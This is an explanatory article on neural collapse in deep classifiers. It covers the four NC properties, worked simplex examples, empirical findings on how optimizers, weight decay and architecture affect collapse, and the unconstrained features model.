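# Neural collapse and feature compression, from image classifiers to language models

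## What is neural collapse?

Neural collapse is a geometric pattern in the last layer of a deep neural network. It appears when engineers train a network to sort inputs into classes and continue after it has stopped making mistakes on its training examples. Inputs with the same label end up at almost the same point in the network's internal space, and the points for different labels spread out so that they are all equally far from one another. Papyan, Han and Donoho named the pattern in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020), after finding it in image classifiers of three designs on seven standard datasets. They described it as four properties, known as NC1 to NC4.

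Neural collapse is different from model collapse, which Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, define as the decline of generative models over successive rounds of training on AI-generated data. It is also different from representation collapse in self-supervised learning (training without human labels), a failure that *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) describes as distinct inputs becoming indistinguishable. Neural collapse merges only inputs that share a label and keeps different labels apart.

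### A classifier and its training

A deep classifier consists of a feature map followed by a linear layer. The feature map comprises every layer except the last. It turns an input $x$, say an image, into a vector $h(x)$ of $p$ numbers, the features of that input. (Some authors call the same vector the last-layer activations; Kothapalli (2022), in *Neural Collapse*, a review of the field, calls it the penultimate-layer features.) The linear layer holds a weight vector $w_c$ and a bias $b_c$ for each of the $C$ classes, and computes one score per class:

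$$z_c = \langle w_c, h(x)\rangle + b_c .$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. The network predicts the class with the highest score. A linear layer can only divide the feature space along flat boundaries, so the feature map must move inputs of different classes to different sides of those boundaries.

Training adjusts the parameters of both parts to lower a loss, averaged over the training examples. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy. For an example whose correct class is $y$, it is

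$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j}} .$$

The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. For finite scores this probability stays below one, so the loss never reaches zero. Suppose there are three classes, and the correct one scores 2 while the others score 0. The answer is right, the probability is 0.79 and the loss is 0.24. Doubling all the scores does not change the answer, but the probability rises to 0.96 and the loss drops to 0.04. Training can therefore keep changing a network that no longer makes errors.

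Left to itself, a network could keep lowering its loss just by inflating its weights. Practitioners usually add weight decay, a penalty on the size of the parameters. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, write the full objective as

$$\sum_{n} \ell\big(W h_\theta(x_n), y_n\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|W\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2 ,$$

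where $W$ stacks the weight vectors of the linear layer (this version has no biases), $\theta$ collects the parameters of the feature map, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Once large weights carry a cost, it starts to matter how the features lie in space, because some arrangements achieve a low loss with smaller weights than others.

Papyan and colleagues call the period after the training error first reaches zero the terminal phase of training. In practice they put its start at 99.9 percent training accuracy, or 99.6 percent for the large ImageNet dataset, because several of the datasets contain mislabelled images that a network may never fit. The loss keeps falling during this phase, even though the network already classifies almost every training image correctly. The four properties describe what the features and weights approach as training continues.

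### Class means and two kinds of spread

Suppose that every class has $N$ training examples, and write $h_{i,c}$ for the features of the $i$-th example of class $c$. The class mean is the average of the features in one class, and the global mean is the average over all of them:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_{i,c}, \qquad \mu_G = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \mu_c .$$

Subtracting the global mean from a class mean gives the centred class mean, $\mu_c - \mu_G$, which locates the class relative to the middle of the data. The centred class means add up to zero.

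A covariance matrix records how widely a set of vectors spreads in each direction. Neural collapse involves three of them, each an average over the training examples:

$$\Sigma_W = \operatorname{Ave}_{i,c}\,(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^\top,$$
$$\Sigma_B = \operatorname{Ave}_{c}\,(\mu_c-\mu_G)(\mu_c-\mu_G)^\top,$$
$$\Sigma_T = \operatorname{Ave}_{i,c}\,(h_{i,c}-\mu_G)(h_{i,c}-\mu_G)^\top .$$

The within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$ measures the scatter of features around their own class mean. The between-class covariance $\Sigma_B$ measures the scatter of the class means around the global mean, and the total covariance $\Sigma_T$ ignores the labels altogether. They satisfy

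$$\Sigma_T = \Sigma_B + \Sigma_W .$$

The identity holds because a feature vector's offset from the global mean is the sum of its offset from its class mean and the class mean's offset from the global mean. The cross terms average to zero because offsets from a class mean average to zero within the class. The identity therefore divides all the variation in the features into the part that the label accounts for and the remainder.

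### The four properties

NC1, variability collapse, is the disappearance of the leftover part: $\Sigma_W \to 0$. Every training example of a class approaches the same point. Since a network can rescale all its features at once, the absolute size of $\Sigma_W$ means little, and Papyan and colleagues measure it against $\Sigma_B$:

$$\text{NC1 measure} = \frac{1}{C}\operatorname{tr}\!\big(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big).$$

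The trace, tr, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, and the dagger marks the pseudoinverse. $\Sigma_B$ has no ordinary inverse when the feature space has $C$ or more dimensions, because $C$ points that add up to zero vary in at most $C-1$ directions. The pseudoinverse inverts $\Sigma_B$ along those directions and is zero along the others. The whole expression is an inverse signal-to-noise ratio, where the class means are the signal and the scatter around them is the noise.

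NC2, the simplex arrangement, concerns the class means alone. The centred means become equally long, and the angle between any two of them becomes the same:

$$\|\mu_c-\mu_G\| - \|\mu_{c'}-\mu_G\| \to 0, \qquad \cos(\mu_c-\mu_G,\ \mu_{c'}-\mu_G) \to -\frac{1}{C-1} \quad (c \neq c').$$

Mathematicians call this configuration a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex ETF. A simplex is the generalisation of the triangle and the tetrahedron to any number of corners; "equiangular" refers to the equal angles, and "tight frame" means that the vectors cover the directions they span evenly. Up to rotation and a common scale, the vectors are the columns of

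$$M^{\star} = \sqrt{\frac{C}{C-1}}\left(I - \frac{1}{C}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\right),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones.

The value $-1/(C-1)$ is the best separation possible. Buchannan, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Neural Collapse*, give a short proof. Take any $C$ vectors of length one and add them up. The squared length of the sum cannot be negative, and it equals $C$ plus the cosines of all $C(C-1)$ ordered pairs. So

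$$0 \le C + C(C-1)\cdot(\text{largest cosine}),$$

and the largest cosine, which belongs to the closest pair, is at least $-1/(C-1)$. Equality requires that all the cosines agree and that the vectors sum to zero, which is exactly the simplex.

The simplex's $C$ corners span $C-1$ dimensions, so it fits into the $p$-dimensional feature space only if $C \le p+1$. (The definition in the 2020 paper requires $p \ge C$, one dimension more than necessary.) Image classifiers usually meet this condition easily. For example, a ResNet50, a common image network, has 2,048 features by default, and the CIFAR-10 dataset has ten classes. Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* that the arrangement does not exist in general for more than $p+1$ classes.

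NC3, self-duality, ties the linear layer to the features. The weight vector of each class comes to point in the same direction as the centred mean of that class, with one scale factor common to all classes. If $\dot M$ is the matrix whose columns are the centred means, then

$$\frac{W^\top}{\|W\|_F} - \frac{\dot M}{\|\dot M\|_F} \to 0 ,$$

where the norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. There is no obvious reason to expect this. A class mean is an average of data, whereas a weight vector is a set of parameters for scoring data. One consequence is that the weight vectors of the classes must also sum to zero, as the centred means do. Zhao and colleagues use the size of that sum as a test: if it does not shrink to zero, then NC2 or NC3 has failed.

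NC4, the nearest-mean rule, describes the network's decisions. The class with the highest score becomes the class whose mean lies closest to the features:

$$\arg\max_c\ \langle w_c, h\rangle + b_c \ \to\ \arg\min_c\ \|h-\mu_c\| .$$

A line of algebra connects this to the properties before it. The squared distance from $h$ to a class mean expands to

$$\|h-\mu_c\|^2 = \|h-\mu_G\|^2 - 2\langle \mu_c-\mu_G,\ h-\mu_G\rangle + \|\mu_c-\mu_G\|^2 .$$

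The first term on the right is the same for every class, and the last term is too, by NC2. The nearest mean is therefore the one with the largest inner product in the middle term. By NC3, that inner product equals the network's score up to scale, as long as the biases compensate for the global mean.

Papyan and colleagues proved that NC3 and NC4 follow when NC1 and NC2 hold exactly and the linear layer is optimal for the features it receives. Their proof covers both the least-squares optimum and the maximum-margin classifier, which gradient descent on cross-entropy tends toward when the features are fixed and separable. The four properties are therefore not independent, and the main thing left to explain is how the features behave.

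### Three classes in a plane

The smallest case that shows the whole pattern has three classes and two features. Put the global mean at the origin and the class means at

$$m_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad m_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad m_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

These are unit vectors 120 degrees apart, pointing to the corners of an equilateral triangle. The cosine between any two is $-1/2$, which matches $-1/(C-1)$ for $C=3$. Averaging the products $m_c m_c^\top$ gives a between-class covariance of half the identity. The horizontal variance is $(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac14)/3 = \tfrac12$, the vertical variance is $(0+\tfrac34+\tfrac34)/3=\tfrac12$, and the off-diagonal terms cancel. The means spread equally in both directions, which makes the frame "tight".

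Now let the features of each class scatter around their mean with covariance $\Sigma_W = 0.01\,I$, which is a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction. The inverse of $\Sigma_B$ is $2I$, so $\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger} = 0.02\,I$. The trace of this matrix is 0.04, and dividing it by the number of classes, 3, gives an NC1 measure of 0.0133. The total covariance is $0.51\,I$, and nearly all of it comes from differences between the class means.

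If the classifier's weights are the class means and its biases are zero, as NC3 allows, a feature vector at $(0.9,\,0.2)$ scores 0.90 for class 1, −0.28 for class 2 and −0.62 for class 3. Its distances from the three means are 0.22, 1.55 and 1.76. Class 1 has both the highest score and the nearest mean, and the other two classes also rank in the same order by either measure.

The boundary between two classes lies halfway between their means, 0.87 from each. As the scatter shrinks, the numbers change as follows:

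| Standard deviation in each direction | NC1 measure | Distance from a mean to the nearest boundary, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.0133 | 8.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.000133 | 87 |

In the first row the clouds overlap. If they are Gaussian, about 7 percent of the features fall on the wrong side of a boundary. In the second row practically none do. From the second row to the third, the NC1 measure falls a hundredfold, but the classifier's answers stay the same. Most of the change in the terminal phase is of this last kind, so it doesn't affect the error rate.

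Values of the NC1 measure are not directly comparable between datasets with different numbers of classes. Suppose the means of $C$ classes have unit length and lie at the corners of a perfect simplex, and each class has variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. NC1 then equals $\sigma^2(C-1)^2/C$, so a variance of 0.01 gives 0.0133 with three classes, 0.081 with ten and 0.98 with a hundred.

The amount of collapse reported also depends on the measure. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) divides the average squared distance of features from their class mean by the average squared distance of class means from the global mean. For the triangle with $\Sigma_W = 0.01\,I$, this ratio is 0.02. If the same triangle is placed in a 100-dimensional feature space with variance 0.01 in each dimension, the ratio rises to 1, but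 the NC1 measure stays at 0.0133 because the pseudoinverse discards the 98 directions in which the class means do not differ.

Real networks cover a similar range of values. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, trained networks with six hidden layers and measured NC1 in the last one. From the start of training to the terminal phase, NC1 fell from 1.25 to 0.004 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from 21.3 to 0.034 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Both datasets have ten classes. By the formula above, an NC1 of 0.034 would correspond to a standard deviation of about 6.5 percent of the length of a class mean. Collapse is a limit that finite training only approaches. Zhao and colleagues note that the measures typically level off at small values above zero, such as 0.05 in one of their runs, and that no rigorous threshold separates a collapsed network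 from one that is close to collapse.

With four classes the triangle becomes a regular tetrahedron. Its corners can be placed at $(1,1,1)$, $(1,-1,-1)$, $(-1,1,-1)$ and $(-1,-1,1)$, each divided by $\sqrt3$. Every pair has cosine $-1/3$, an angle of about 109.5 degrees. Four such vectors do not fit in a plane because, even in a square, neighbouring corners are 90 degrees apart and opposite corners are 180 degrees apart. As the number of classes grows, the common angle falls towards 90 degrees. It is about 96.4 degrees for ten classes and 90.06 degrees for a thousand, so the directions in a thousand-class simplex are almost perpendicular.

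### Why the pattern was unexpected

Classification does not require this geometry. In the triangle example, each class has a 120-degree sector of the plane, and a feature vector anywhere in its class's sector gets the right label. The training examples of class 1 could be scattered across their sector, some near the boundary and some far out, and all still be classified correctly. More generally, Hui and colleagues point out that a network can have the same decision boundaries as a collapsed one without its features collapsing, and that neither a low training loss nor good performance on new data requires collapse. The class means need not be symmetric either, since suitable weights can easily separate three classes at unequal distances and angles.

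Papyan and colleagues found that training headed for the same small family of solutions, which differ only by rotation and scale. They wrote that a statistician might expect training to produce a quite arbitrary classifier that varied with the dataset and architecture. Modern classifiers have enough adjustable parameters to memorise their training data, so a great many parameter settings fit it perfectly. Standard arguments also suggested that noise in the data would cause disproportionate changes in the fitted parameters.

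Neural collapse describes a network's features on its training examples. Hui and colleagues define variability collapse as the features of all training examples with the same label converging to a single point, different for each label, as the number of training steps grows without limit. The definition puts no condition on inputs outside the training set, so a network could satisfy it and still label new images at random.

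## How reliably does collapse appear in trained image classifiers?

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 image classifiers for the study that named neural collapse. They paired three families of convolutional networks (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) with seven datasets that have between ten and a thousand classes: MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and ImageNet. For each of the 21 pairings they tried 25 learning rates, or 10 for ImageNet, and kept the network with the lowest test error at the end of training. Their graphs therefore show 21 networks, chosen for accuracy without regard to geometry.

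The set-up was simpler than everyday practice. Every class had the same number of examples, which meant cutting ImageNet to 600 images per class and MNIST to 5,000 per class. Training did not use data augmentation, the common practice of adding randomly cropped or flipped copies of the images. The optimizer was stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with weight decay and momentum. SGD moves the parameters a step against the gradient of the loss, computed on one small batch of examples at a time. Momentum smooths these steps by keeping a running total of past gradients. Training lasted 350 epochs, or passes through the data (300 for ImageNet), and the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, dropped tenfold at two points.

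At intervals they ran the training images through the network, computed the class means and covariances, and tracked these quantities, all of which are zero under exact collapse:

| Property | Quantity tracked |
|---|---|
| NC1 | The NC1 measure, $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^\dagger)/C$ |
| NC2, equal lengths | Standard deviation of the lengths of the centred class means, divided by their average |
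| NC2, equal angles | Standard deviation of the cosines between pairs of class means, and their average distance from $-1/(C-1)$ |
| NC3 | Squared distance between the weight matrix and the matrix of centred means, each scaled to norm one |
| NC4 | Share of test images on which the network and the nearest-mean rule disagree |

They also checked the lengths and angles of the weight vectors. All the measures fell during training and kept falling after the training error reached zero, and NC1 was still falling well into the terminal phase. Most of the networks also gained a little test accuracy in that phase.

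The NC4 result by itself is weak evidence of collapse. Zhao and colleagues later found that the nearest-mean rule holds whenever training accuracy approaches 100 percent, whether or not the other three properties hold.

### Weaker collapse on harder data

The amount of collapse varied greatly between datasets. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, point out that in the 2020 graphs NC1 is around 0.0001 for MNIST but above 1 for ImageNet. Part of the gap comes from the number of classes, because the same scatter in every direction gives an NC1 about 120 times larger with a thousand classes than with ten. After adjusting for this, ImageNet's NC1 is still at least roughly 80 times MNIST's.

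An NC1 of 1 is far from collapse to a point. If the class means form a perfect simplex, a typical feature vector lies about as far from its class mean as the class mean lies from the global mean, counting only the directions in which class means differ. A network with this much scatter can still classify its training images almost perfectly. With a thousand classes, the scatter is spread over 999 directions. If it is spread evenly, the standard deviation in each direction is about 3 percent of the distance from the global mean to a class mean, and the nearest boundary is about 22 standard deviations from the class mean.

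Zhu and colleagues also compare the two datasets by a simpler ratio, the spread of a class divided by the length of its uncentred mean. This ratio averages 0.33 on ImageNet and 0.00075 on MNIST. On ImageNet, the weight vectors have similar lengths but unequal angles between them, and classes with low accuracy have more scatter than those with high accuracy. Zhu and colleagues attribute the lack of collapse to the difficulty of the task, to early stopping, which ends training before a long terminal phase, and to data augmentation, which adds variation within each class. The MNIST comparison supports the first explanation, since they trained a ResNet-18 on MNIST with the same configuration. They argue for the other two but don't measure their effects separately.

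The length of training matters on smaller tasks as well. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports no strong evidence of variability collapse within the standard number of training steps for a ResNet-50 on the photograph datasets Waterbirds and CelebA. The same was true of BERT, a text network, on two text datasets.

### Normalisation, weight decay and momentum

Several parts of the 2020 training recipe turned out to affect collapse. Pan and Cao (2023), in *Towards Understanding Neural Collapse*, studied weight decay together with batch normalisation, which gives each feature a standard mean and variance across the current batch. They trained networks of four and six layers on synthetic data and looked at the class whose members were least aligned and the pair of classes that were least separated. With batch normalisation, stronger weight decay brought both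 closer to the collapsed arrangement.

They also proved a bound for a simplified model with normalised features. When the loss is within $\epsilon$ of its minimum, the average cosine between features of the same class is, for most classes, at least

$$1 - O\!\left((C/\lambda)^{O(C)}\sqrt{\epsilon}\right).$$

The guarantee improves as the weight decay $\lambda$ grows or the loss gap shrinks, but its constants are enormous. With $C = 10$ classes and $\lambda = 0.0005$, the ratio $C/\lambda$ is 20,000, and the bound raises it to a power that grows with the number of classes. The theorem supports the direction of the effect but can't be used to predict how far a real network will collapse.

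Zhao and colleagues trained ResNet9, a small ResNet, on FashionMNIST using SGD without weight decay. Every run reached perfect training accuracy within 40 epochs, but the lowest NC1 was still about 0.2 after 2,000 epochs. With weight decay, their best run reached about 0.02 in 200 epochs. The comparison somewhat favors weight decay because that run was the best of many, but the gap is tenfold. They do not rule out that collapse would eventually occur without weight decay.

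Momentum also affected collapse. Two runs with the same weight decay but different momentum (0.7 and 0.9) ended at almost the same training loss, yet their collapse measures differed considerably. A low loss is therefore not enough to determine which geometry a network has reached.

### Why the optimizer matters

The same team's main experiment compared six optimizers on two networks (ResNet9 and VGG9) and three datasets (MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10). The team trained each combination of optimizer, network and dataset with 108 settings of learning rate, momentum and weight decay, for a total of 3,888 runs of 200 epochs each. The analysis uses only the runs that reached at least 99 percent training accuracy, about 2,500 of them.

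Their new measure, NC0, is the length of the sum of the weight vectors, divided by the number of features $p$:

$$\text{NC0} = \frac{1}{p}\left\|\sum_{c=1}^{C} w_c\right\| .$$

Under full collapse, the weight vectors sum to zero because they are proportional to the centred class means, which also sum to zero. A sum that stays large therefore contradicts NC3, but a sum near zero is not enough to establish collapse, because many unevenly arranged sets of vectors also sum to zero.

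The advantage of NC0 is that its course during training can be calculated. For one training example, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to $w_c$ is $(p_c - y_c)\,h$, where $p_c$ is the probability that the network assigns to class $c$, and $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Both the probabilities and the $y_c$ add up to one, so

$$\sum_{c} \nabla_{w_c}\ell = \Big(\sum_c p_c - \sum_c y_c\Big)h = 0 .$$

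The loss gradient therefore never moves the sum of the weight vectors under SGD. Only weight decay can shrink it.

Weight decay can be coupled or decoupled. Coupled decay adds $\lambda W$ to the loss gradient before the optimizer processes it. Decoupled decay shrinks the weights by a small factor in a separate step, so the optimizer processes only the loss gradient. The two give identical updates for SGD without momentum.

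With momentum, both coupled and decoupled weight decay shrink the sum of the weights to zero exponentially, but coupled decay does so faster. Decoupled decay multiplies the sum by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Coupled decay also builds up in the momentum term, so the paper's recursion gives a rate of about $\eta\lambda/(1-\beta)$ for momentum $\beta$, which is ten times faster at the common setting of $\beta=0.9$.

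Adaptive optimizers break the cancellation. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, so that all parameters move at a similar pace. Standard Adam couples the weight decay; its successor AdamW decouples it, as many modern optimizers do by default. Zhao and colleagues analysed the difference in a special case of Adam called sign gradient descent, which keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. They fixed the features at a perfect simplex, set the weights to zero and trained only the weights:

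1. In each coordinate, the loss pushes the weight of one class up and the weights of the other $C-1$ classes down. The single upward push is as strong as all the downward pushes together.
2. Taking signs makes every push equally strong. The coordinate's sum now drifts down by $(C-2)\eta$ per step, or $8\eta$ with ten classes.
3. Decoupled decay shrinks the weights in proportion to their size, which slows the drift until the two balance. The sum settles at a magnitude of $(C-2)/\lambda$ in every coordinate and never returns to zero.
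4. Coupled decay enters before the optimizer takes the sign. Once $\lambda$ times a weight exceeds the loss gradient, the sign flips and the weight turns back. The upward-moving weight has a loss gradient $C-1$ times as large as each of the others, so it comes to rest at $C-1$ times their size, with the opposite sign. The sum then returns to zero, provided that the learning rate decays on a suitable schedule.

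The proof covers only this simplified case, but the experiments support the same conclusion. The final values for ResNet9 on FashionMNIST are below, with the change since the start of training in brackets. Signum updates the weights using the sign of the momentum term. SGDW and SignumW are versions of SGD and Signum with decoupled weight decay.

| Optimizer | Weight decay | NC0 | NC1 | NC2 | NC3 |
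|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | coupled | 0.0002 | 0.05 (−99.3%) | 0.29 (−63%) | 0.35 (−75%) |
| SGDW | decoupled | 0.55 | 0.26 (−96.3%) | 0.46 (−42%) | 0.80 (−44%) |
| Adam | coupled | 0.34 | 0.04 (−99.5%) | 0.29 (−64%) | 0.29 (−80%) |
| AdamW | decoupled | 5.33 | 0.20 (−97.2%) | 0.54 (−32%) | 0.78 (−45%) |
| Signum | coupled | 0.78 | 0.13 (−98.1%) | 0.50 (−37%) | 0.58 (−59%) |
| SignumW | decoupled | 3,186 | 0.30 (−95.7%) | 1.15 (+44%) | 1.40 (−1%) |

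With AdamW, within-class spread relative to between-class spread (NC1) still fell by 97 percent, but the class means and weights remained far from the symmetric arrangement, and the sum of the weights grew during training. Someone who measured only NC1 could easily have concluded that the network had collapsed.

SGDW looks about as bad as AdamW on NC1 to NC3 in this table, but for a different reason. Its sum of weights had fallen by 69 percent and was still falling toward zero. When Zhao and colleagues picked the run with the lowest NC3 for each optimizer, SGDW reached an NC3 of 0.10, slightly better than SGD's 0.13. The best AdamW run only got down to 0.49, and its NC0 was 8.09.

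That AdamW run also had an NC1 of 0.01 and an NC2 of 0.14, the lowest NC2 of the four optimizers compared. AdamW can therefore produce tight classes with nearly symmetric means, at least under very strong weight decay (5 in this run). But the means did not match the weights. The team calls this partial neural collapse. It does not contradict the 2020 proof that NC3 follows from NC1 and NC2, because that proof assumes an optimal linear layer, and AdamW seems to reach a different one.

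Further runs make it unlikely that AdamW merely takes longer to reach collapse. Extending training to 2,000 epochs improved NC1 and NC2 in some cases but barely changed NC0 and NC3. When total weight decay was held fixed and gradually shifted from decoupled to coupled, NC0, NC2 and NC3 improved smoothly, while validation accuracy hardly changed. A ResNet50 on ImageNet showed the same contrast between Adam and AdamW. The pattern was less consistent in a small vision transformer, where NC3 first fell and then rose as weight decay increased, under both optimizers.

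### Depth, activation and the size of the features

Rupa (2026), in *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, asked what determines when collapse happens. Most of the experiments trained plain fully connected networks on MNIST, using cross-entropy for the first 200 epochs and mean squared error after that. Mean squared error penalises the squared difference between each score and its target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Rupa counted a network as collapsed when its total within-class variance divided by its total between-class variance fell below 0.01.

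Switching the loss was necessary in this setting. With cross-entropy alone, a network with five hidden layers passed 99 percent training accuracy by epoch 20, but the ratio never dropped below 0.076 in 600 epochs. After a switch to squared error, the ratio in networks of this kind fell below 0.01 at around epoch 300. The 2020 study had obtained strong collapse on MNIST with cross-entropy throughout, but it used convolutional networks, SGD and stronger weight decay. Rupa's networks were fully connected, had no batch normalisation and were trained with Adam. Any of these differences could explain the different results.

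The average epoch of collapse fell from 383 to 257 as network width grew from 128 to 1,024 units. Raising weight decay from 0.00001 to 0.00005 or 0.0001 brought collapse forward from epoch 380 to about epoch 290, but at 0.0005 the ratio stalled near 0.03 in all three runs. SGD had worked with that same value in 2020, so a good setting for one optimizer and loss may not work for another.

Rupa also reports that networks with three hidden layers collapse faster than those with two, five or seven, but the evidence is weak. The networks with two and three layers only had to meet a looser cutoff of 0.05, and their average times, 273 and 250 epochs, differ by less than the variation between runs. The fair comparison is between five and seven layers, where the deeper network was slower (340 epochs versus 297).

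The activation function, the nonlinear operation applied to each unit, affected how far collapse went. Networks with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, or its variant LeakyReLU crossed the 0.01 cutoff. Networks with the smoother functions tanh and GELU crossed only the 0.05 cutoff, and those with SiLU levelled off without cleanly crossing either.

The study's main finding concerns the average length of the feature vectors, which in a baseline run shrank from about 27 early in training to 1.06 at collapse. Across 12 ReLU runs with different widths, depths and weight decays, the length at collapse had a mean of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 0.07. This length depends on the combination of network and dataset. For a ResNet-20, it was 5.87 on MNIST and 1.52 on CIFAR-10.

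To test whether short features cause collapse, Rupa multiplied the weights of the last hidden layer by 0.3 or 3 at the end of the cross-entropy phase. This changed the average feature length from 16 to 5 or 49. In all the networks, the length then settled near 1.1, and collapse occurred at about the same time as in networks whose weights were not rescaled. So this length is a feature of the collapsed state, and raising or lowering it beforehand does not make collapse happen sooner. A calculation explains why the length is near 1. If features and weights share a simplex arrangement and have equal length, squared error with weak weight decay is lowest at a length of $\sqrt{(C-1)/C}$, which is 0.95 for ten classes. This result depends on the target value of 1, so there is no reason to expect the same length under cross-entropy.

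Rupa could not obtain a valid collapse on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and suspected that the two-phase procedure was poorly suited to so many classes. But Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto reached an NC1 of 0.0013 on that dataset with fully connected networks trained on squared error from the start, so a hundred classes evidently do not prevent collapse by themselves.

### Deciding whether a network has collapsed

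The measures level off above zero, so whether a network counts as collapsed depends on how small the values must be. Zhao and colleagues compare each value with the one at the start of training and with the smallest value in any of their experiments, rather than use a fixed cutoff, because the measures have different scales. Their lowest NC2 and NC3 values were around 0.1, while NC1 could be ten times smaller. Rupa uses fixed cutoffs and a different ratio, so the two approaches can disagree about the same network. The SGD run in the table above, with an NC1 of 0.05, is one of the two strongest cases of collapse there. But if its class means are close to a simplex, its value on Rupa's ratio would be at least five times the 0.01 cutoff.

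Published papers have already reached different conclusions for this reason. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan reported in 2025 that AdamW leads to neural collapse, based on NC3 values around 0.5. Zhao and colleagues consider values of that size misleading because their own AdamW runs reached them while NC0 grew.

The four properties should also be reported separately because they progress at different rates. In Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto's networks, NC1 fell by a factor of several hundred or more on every dataset, while the distance of the class means from a simplex fell by a factor of only 2.6 to 7. The small remaining scatter also has structure. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto computed the correlations between units within each class, which do not depend on the overall size of the scatter, and compared them between two random halves of the class. The correlations differed more between the halves after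 the terminal phase than at the start of training. This may be partly because a quarter to a half of the last-layer units, depending on the dataset, had stopped responding to any example of a given class.

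## Why does training arrange the classes so symmetrically?

Papyan and colleagues proved that NC3 and NC4 follow from NC1 and NC2 when the linear layer is optimal, so theories of neural collapse concentrate on the features. Most of these theories show that the collapsed arrangement is the most efficient way to reach a low loss. They do not necessarily show that training finds this arrangement, and sometimes it does not.

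### From symmetric features to matching weights

The proof for squared error starts from a formula that Webb and Lowe published in 1990. For fixed features, the weights and biases with the lowest mean squared error are

$$W = \frac{1}{C}\,\dot M^\top \Sigma_T^{\dagger}, \qquad b = \frac{1}{C}\mathbf{1} - W\mu_G ,$$

where the columns of $\dot M$ are the centred class means. The rest takes three steps:

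1. Under NC1 the within-class covariance is zero, so the total covariance $\Sigma_T$ equals the between-class covariance, which is $\dot M \dot M^\top / C$. Substituting this gives $W = \dot M^\top(\dot M\dot M^\top)^\dagger = \dot M^\dagger$.
2. The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly it stretches space along each of its main directions. A pseudoinverse transposes the matrix and turns each nonzero singular value into its reciprocal. Under NC2 the $C-1$ nonzero singular values of $\dot M$ are all equal, so taking reciprocals only changes the overall scale, and $W = \alpha \dot M^\top$ for some number $\alpha$. This is NC3.
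3. The biases cancel the effect of the global mean. NC4 then follows because all the class means are equally far from the global mean.

For the triangle of three classes in a plane, $\dot M\dot M^\top$ is $1.5\,I$, so each weight vector is two thirds of its class mean and each bias is one third. At the mean of class 1, the score for class 1 is $\tfrac23+\tfrac13=1$ and the other two are $-\tfrac13+\tfrac13=0$, which match the targets exactly. If the class means were closer together in one direction, the reciprocals in step 2 would make the weights larger in that direction, and the weights would no longer point along the means.

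For cross-entropy, Papyan and colleagues used the maximum-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that make the correct class's score at least 1 higher than every other score. When the features have collapsed to the corners of a simplex, these weights are again proportional to the centred class means.

### The unconstrained features model

To explain the features themselves, Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020) used a simplified model in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*. They reasoned that a network large enough to memorise its training set can place the features of each training example almost anywhere. They therefore dropped the feature map and treated each feature vector $h_{i,c}$ as a free variable, which training adjusts directly along with the weights. This unconstrained features model has no input images, so it cannot classify anything outside the training set.

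Mixon and colleagues used squared error without any penalty on size. Later versions used cross-entropy, which needs some limit on size because larger scores would always lower the loss. Lu and Steinerberger fixed the lengths of the features and weights. Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, capped the average squared lengths instead. The version closest to ordinary training comes from Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (a different paper from the ImageNet study by Zhu, Zhao and colleagues). They minimise

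$$\frac{1}{CN}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(Wh_{i,c}+b,\,c\big)+\frac{\lambda_W}{2}\|W\|_F^2+\frac{\lambda_H}{2}\|H\|_F^2+\frac{\lambda_b}{2}\|b\|^2 ,$$

where the columns of $H$ are the feature vectors of all $CN$ training examples and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss.

In ordinary training, weight decay applies to the parameters of the earlier layers, whereas here the penalty applies to the features that those layers produce. Zhu and colleagues justify the change by noting that, for bounded inputs, small weights in every layer force the features to be small too. Fang and colleagues give a longer derivation:

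1. They separate the last layer's weights from all the others and replace the two weight-decay penalties with two caps on squared size.
2. They consider the set of all feature matrices that the earlier layers could produce within their cap.
3. They assume that this set is roughly an ellipsoid, which amounts to a cap on the average squared length of the features.

The third step is an assumption, and Fang and colleagues say the derivation lacks rigour. If the cap replaced squared length with a norm built from any other power of the entries, the model would not produce neural collapse.

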